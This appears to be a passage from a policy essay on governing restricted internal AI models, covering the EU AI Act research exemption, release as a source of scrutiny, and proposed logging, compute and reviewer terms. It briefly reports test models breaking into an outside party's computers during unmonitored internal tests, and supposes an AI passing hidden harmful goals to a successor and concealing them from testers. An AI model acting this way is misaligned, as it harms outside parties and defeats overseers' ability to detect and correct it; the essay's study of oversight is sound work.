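A restricted model might avoid the EU's rules because its developer uses it only for research. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts a system only if its developer built it specifically for scientific research and uses it for nothing else. Kwon and Casper's examples are systems for interpretability research and "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. Using AI to speed up the development of a commercial model should not qualify.

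The exemption requires a model to be developed specifically for science and used only for science. A typical restricted model would probably meet only the second condition, because the company would have trained it as a general frontier model and then decided to reserve it for the safety team. A company that planned the restriction before training could make a better case. Regulators haven't yet tested these limits.

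If the exemption did apply, the company would have fewer legal duties because it had promised to use the model only for safety research. That would be a strange result for a model as dangerous as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, which was also for research only. But the exemption would also give the company a legal reason to keep its promise, since using the model for product work would end the exemption. The strength of that incentive would depend on how likely outsiders were to find out.

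Outside the exemption, the act applies not only to products for sale but also to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think most internal models would fall under it once their developers connect them to tools and infrastructure. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. But if a model is never sold, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework and any incident reports, not the detailed report on the model.

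### Release as a source of scrutiny

Some critics would rather end the secrecy than regulate it. They argue that releasing a model protects its safeguards because thousands of people can then look for weaknesses in them, and that a company that keeps a model to itself loses this help. *Model access for third parties* lists five ways outsiders can fall behind a company's own staff, and ranks never releasing the best models as the most serious.

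The Hugging Face incident is a good example for the critics because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount, the victim announced it before OpenAI did. The public learned of a failure in an internal test because the models had broken into someone else's computers. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have disclosed the failure later, or perhaps not at all.

The AI Futures Notes essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues more broadly that a rule delaying only a model's release takes effect too late. Suppose a company uses one AI internally to build a second, much more capable one, then tests the second carefully before releasing it. If the first AI had harmful goals, it could have passed them on, and the second may be capable enough to hide them from the testers. The best time to intervene is therefore before the first AI starts work on its successor. Delaying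 release also leaves the public unaware of how capable AI has become. The essay suggests that, at least for models that can almost automate AI research, companies should release each one before using it for that research.

Brinton would make this compulsory for all models. Companies could use only publicly released models for their own research and development, so outsiders could see what the companies' researchers are working with. Brinton doesn't expect the rule to slow AI enough by itself, but thinks it would be clear and cost companies little revenue. Willison (2026) quotes a variant from the programmer Jeremy Howard, who suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should have to stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could go on using it.

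Brinton's rule would be easier to enforce than a restriction to safety research, because anyone can check whether a model is on sale. It would also increase the pressure to finish testing before release. Today, if a company spends an extra week testing a model, it loses a week of sales, but its researchers can usually use the model in the meantime. Under Brinton's rule, they would have to wait too, so both the sales department and the capability researchers would want the tests to end. Patel's version weakens this effect slightly, because researchers would have to wait another 90 days after release, but every extra week of testing would still delay them by a week.

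If "research and development" included safety research, Brinton's rule would ban restricted models altogether. The safety team couldn't study a dangerous model until the public had it, when the study should come first. A workable version would have to exempt safety research, and someone would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

The strongest reply to the critics is that releasing a model also gives it to people who want to misuse it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that, above a certain level of capability, models whose weights anyone can download could help amateurs make biological weapons, and that expected deaths would keep rising as the models improved. Much of that expected harm comes from unlikely but enormous disasters, so a few years without an attack would be weak evidence of safety. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA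 would reduce the danger.

A company that sells access through its own servers can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, so this kind of release is less dangerous than making the weights downloadable. AI Futures Notes considers the risk of a catastrophe from misuse of Mythos-level models quite low. It accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear and the long-run effect is probably harmful. Defenders also need access, and society may cope better with several small jumps in capability than with one large one. These are reasonable arguments for releasing many internal models, but they are weaker for a model that its developer restricted because it could give amateurs a weapon.

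Release would also expose the wrong safeguards to scrutiny, because the public can test a product's filters but not the sandbox, access list or monitoring that the company uses for its own experiments. None of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of customers in July 2026 could have discovered that its cybersecurity tests were running without monitoring. A company also wouldn't release the helpful-only version that its safety team might use every day. An inspector who can read the company's logs would learn much more about the internal safeguards than a customer.

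An inspector can't replace everything that release provides. Outside scientists still couldn't run their own experiments on the model, and voters would know less about what AI can do. Keeping the results secret would cause further harm. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that when companies hoard safety methods, their rivals release models that those methods would have made safer, and other researchers waste effort repeating the work. A company could avoid much of that harm by publishing what its safety team learns while keeping the model itself inside.

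### Terms of a credible restriction

A credible restriction would need a written list of permitted tasks. Kwon and Casper point out that pharmaceutical companies submit detailed trial plans to the US regulator before they begin testing. A safety team could file each research plan with an outside reviewer before starting work. The rule would also have to specify which models it covers. If it covered only the original weights, another team could train a copy for coding and sell that. It should therefore include copies, retrained versions and models trained on the original's output.

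People can describe almost any task as safety research, so the list should be based on what the model does for the company. Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on questions such as whether a company relies on a system's work and whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure. For a restricted model, a useful question would be whether any other team would have to stop work if the model were switched off. If so, its use has already widened. A limit on compute would be a cruder test but easier to check. If the approved plans needed 100 units a month and the model used 150, someone would have to explain the difference.

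The company would need logs of every session and every change to the model, stored where the model's users and their managers couldn't edit them. A reviewer could read a random sample instead of every log. If 1% of sessions broke the rules, a sample of 100 would include at least one violation 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. The reviewer would still have to recognise the violation, which will often be easy with product code but less often with a repair to a reward model.

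The safety team should get a share of the company's current compute, on chips as good as everyone else's, with monitoring budgeted separately. The Superalignment team had no such terms. The reviewer should see the actual compute figures every quarter, so that team members wouldn't have to resign to make a shortage public. Other teams could borrow the safety team's idle chips, but they couldn't use the restricted model that runs on them.

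The outside check could build on METR's pilot, with a few changes. Inspections would follow a fixed calendar, and the reviewer would announce publicly if a company withdrew. A government or an industry-wide fund could pay the reviewer, so that it depended less on any one company. Giving the reviewer an account on the model would technically be a release to an outsider, but the reviewer would not always need one. It could read the logs and choose tests for the company's staff to run while it watched.

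The reviewer would also need legal backing, because a company can ignore a critical report. Kwon and Casper list several possible penalties, including fines that rise with revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent how the company uses its internal systems. Another is to stop a company from releasing models until it has shown that its internal ones comply. This could work well for a restricted model. Although the company doesn't sell that model, it would lose sales of its others if it didn't comply, so commercial pressure would favour the safeguards. The government should set out the procedure in advance. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim criticised the White House for "making it up as it goes along" when deciding who could have access to dangerous capabilities.

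Some exceptions will be reasonable, such as lending the model to the security team during an attack on the company's own network. An emergency exception could begin immediately if the company told the reviewer the same day and the access ended after, say, 72 hours. Any other exception should require the consent of both the board and the reviewer and apply to a single task, and the company should publish the exception and the reason for it.

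A slow procedure would discourage casual requests, but the expense alone wouldn't deter a large company. If a stalled training run costs $1 million a day and approval takes two weeks, waiting costs $14 million. Anthropic took in that much in less than three hours, on average, in the second quarter of 2026. Having to explain the exception publicly, and possibly suspend a product launch while the reviewer examines it, would deter a company more.

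The rules would also have to specify what happens when a rival catches up. Anthropic gave ChatGPT's launch as its reason for releasing the first Claude, and any company will be able to make the same argument when a competitor uses a similar model without the restriction. If the rules allow an exception for a rival's progress, the restriction will end when competition is strongest. If they don't, the company may fall behind, and its executives are unlikely to accept that risk unless a law restricts their rivals too.
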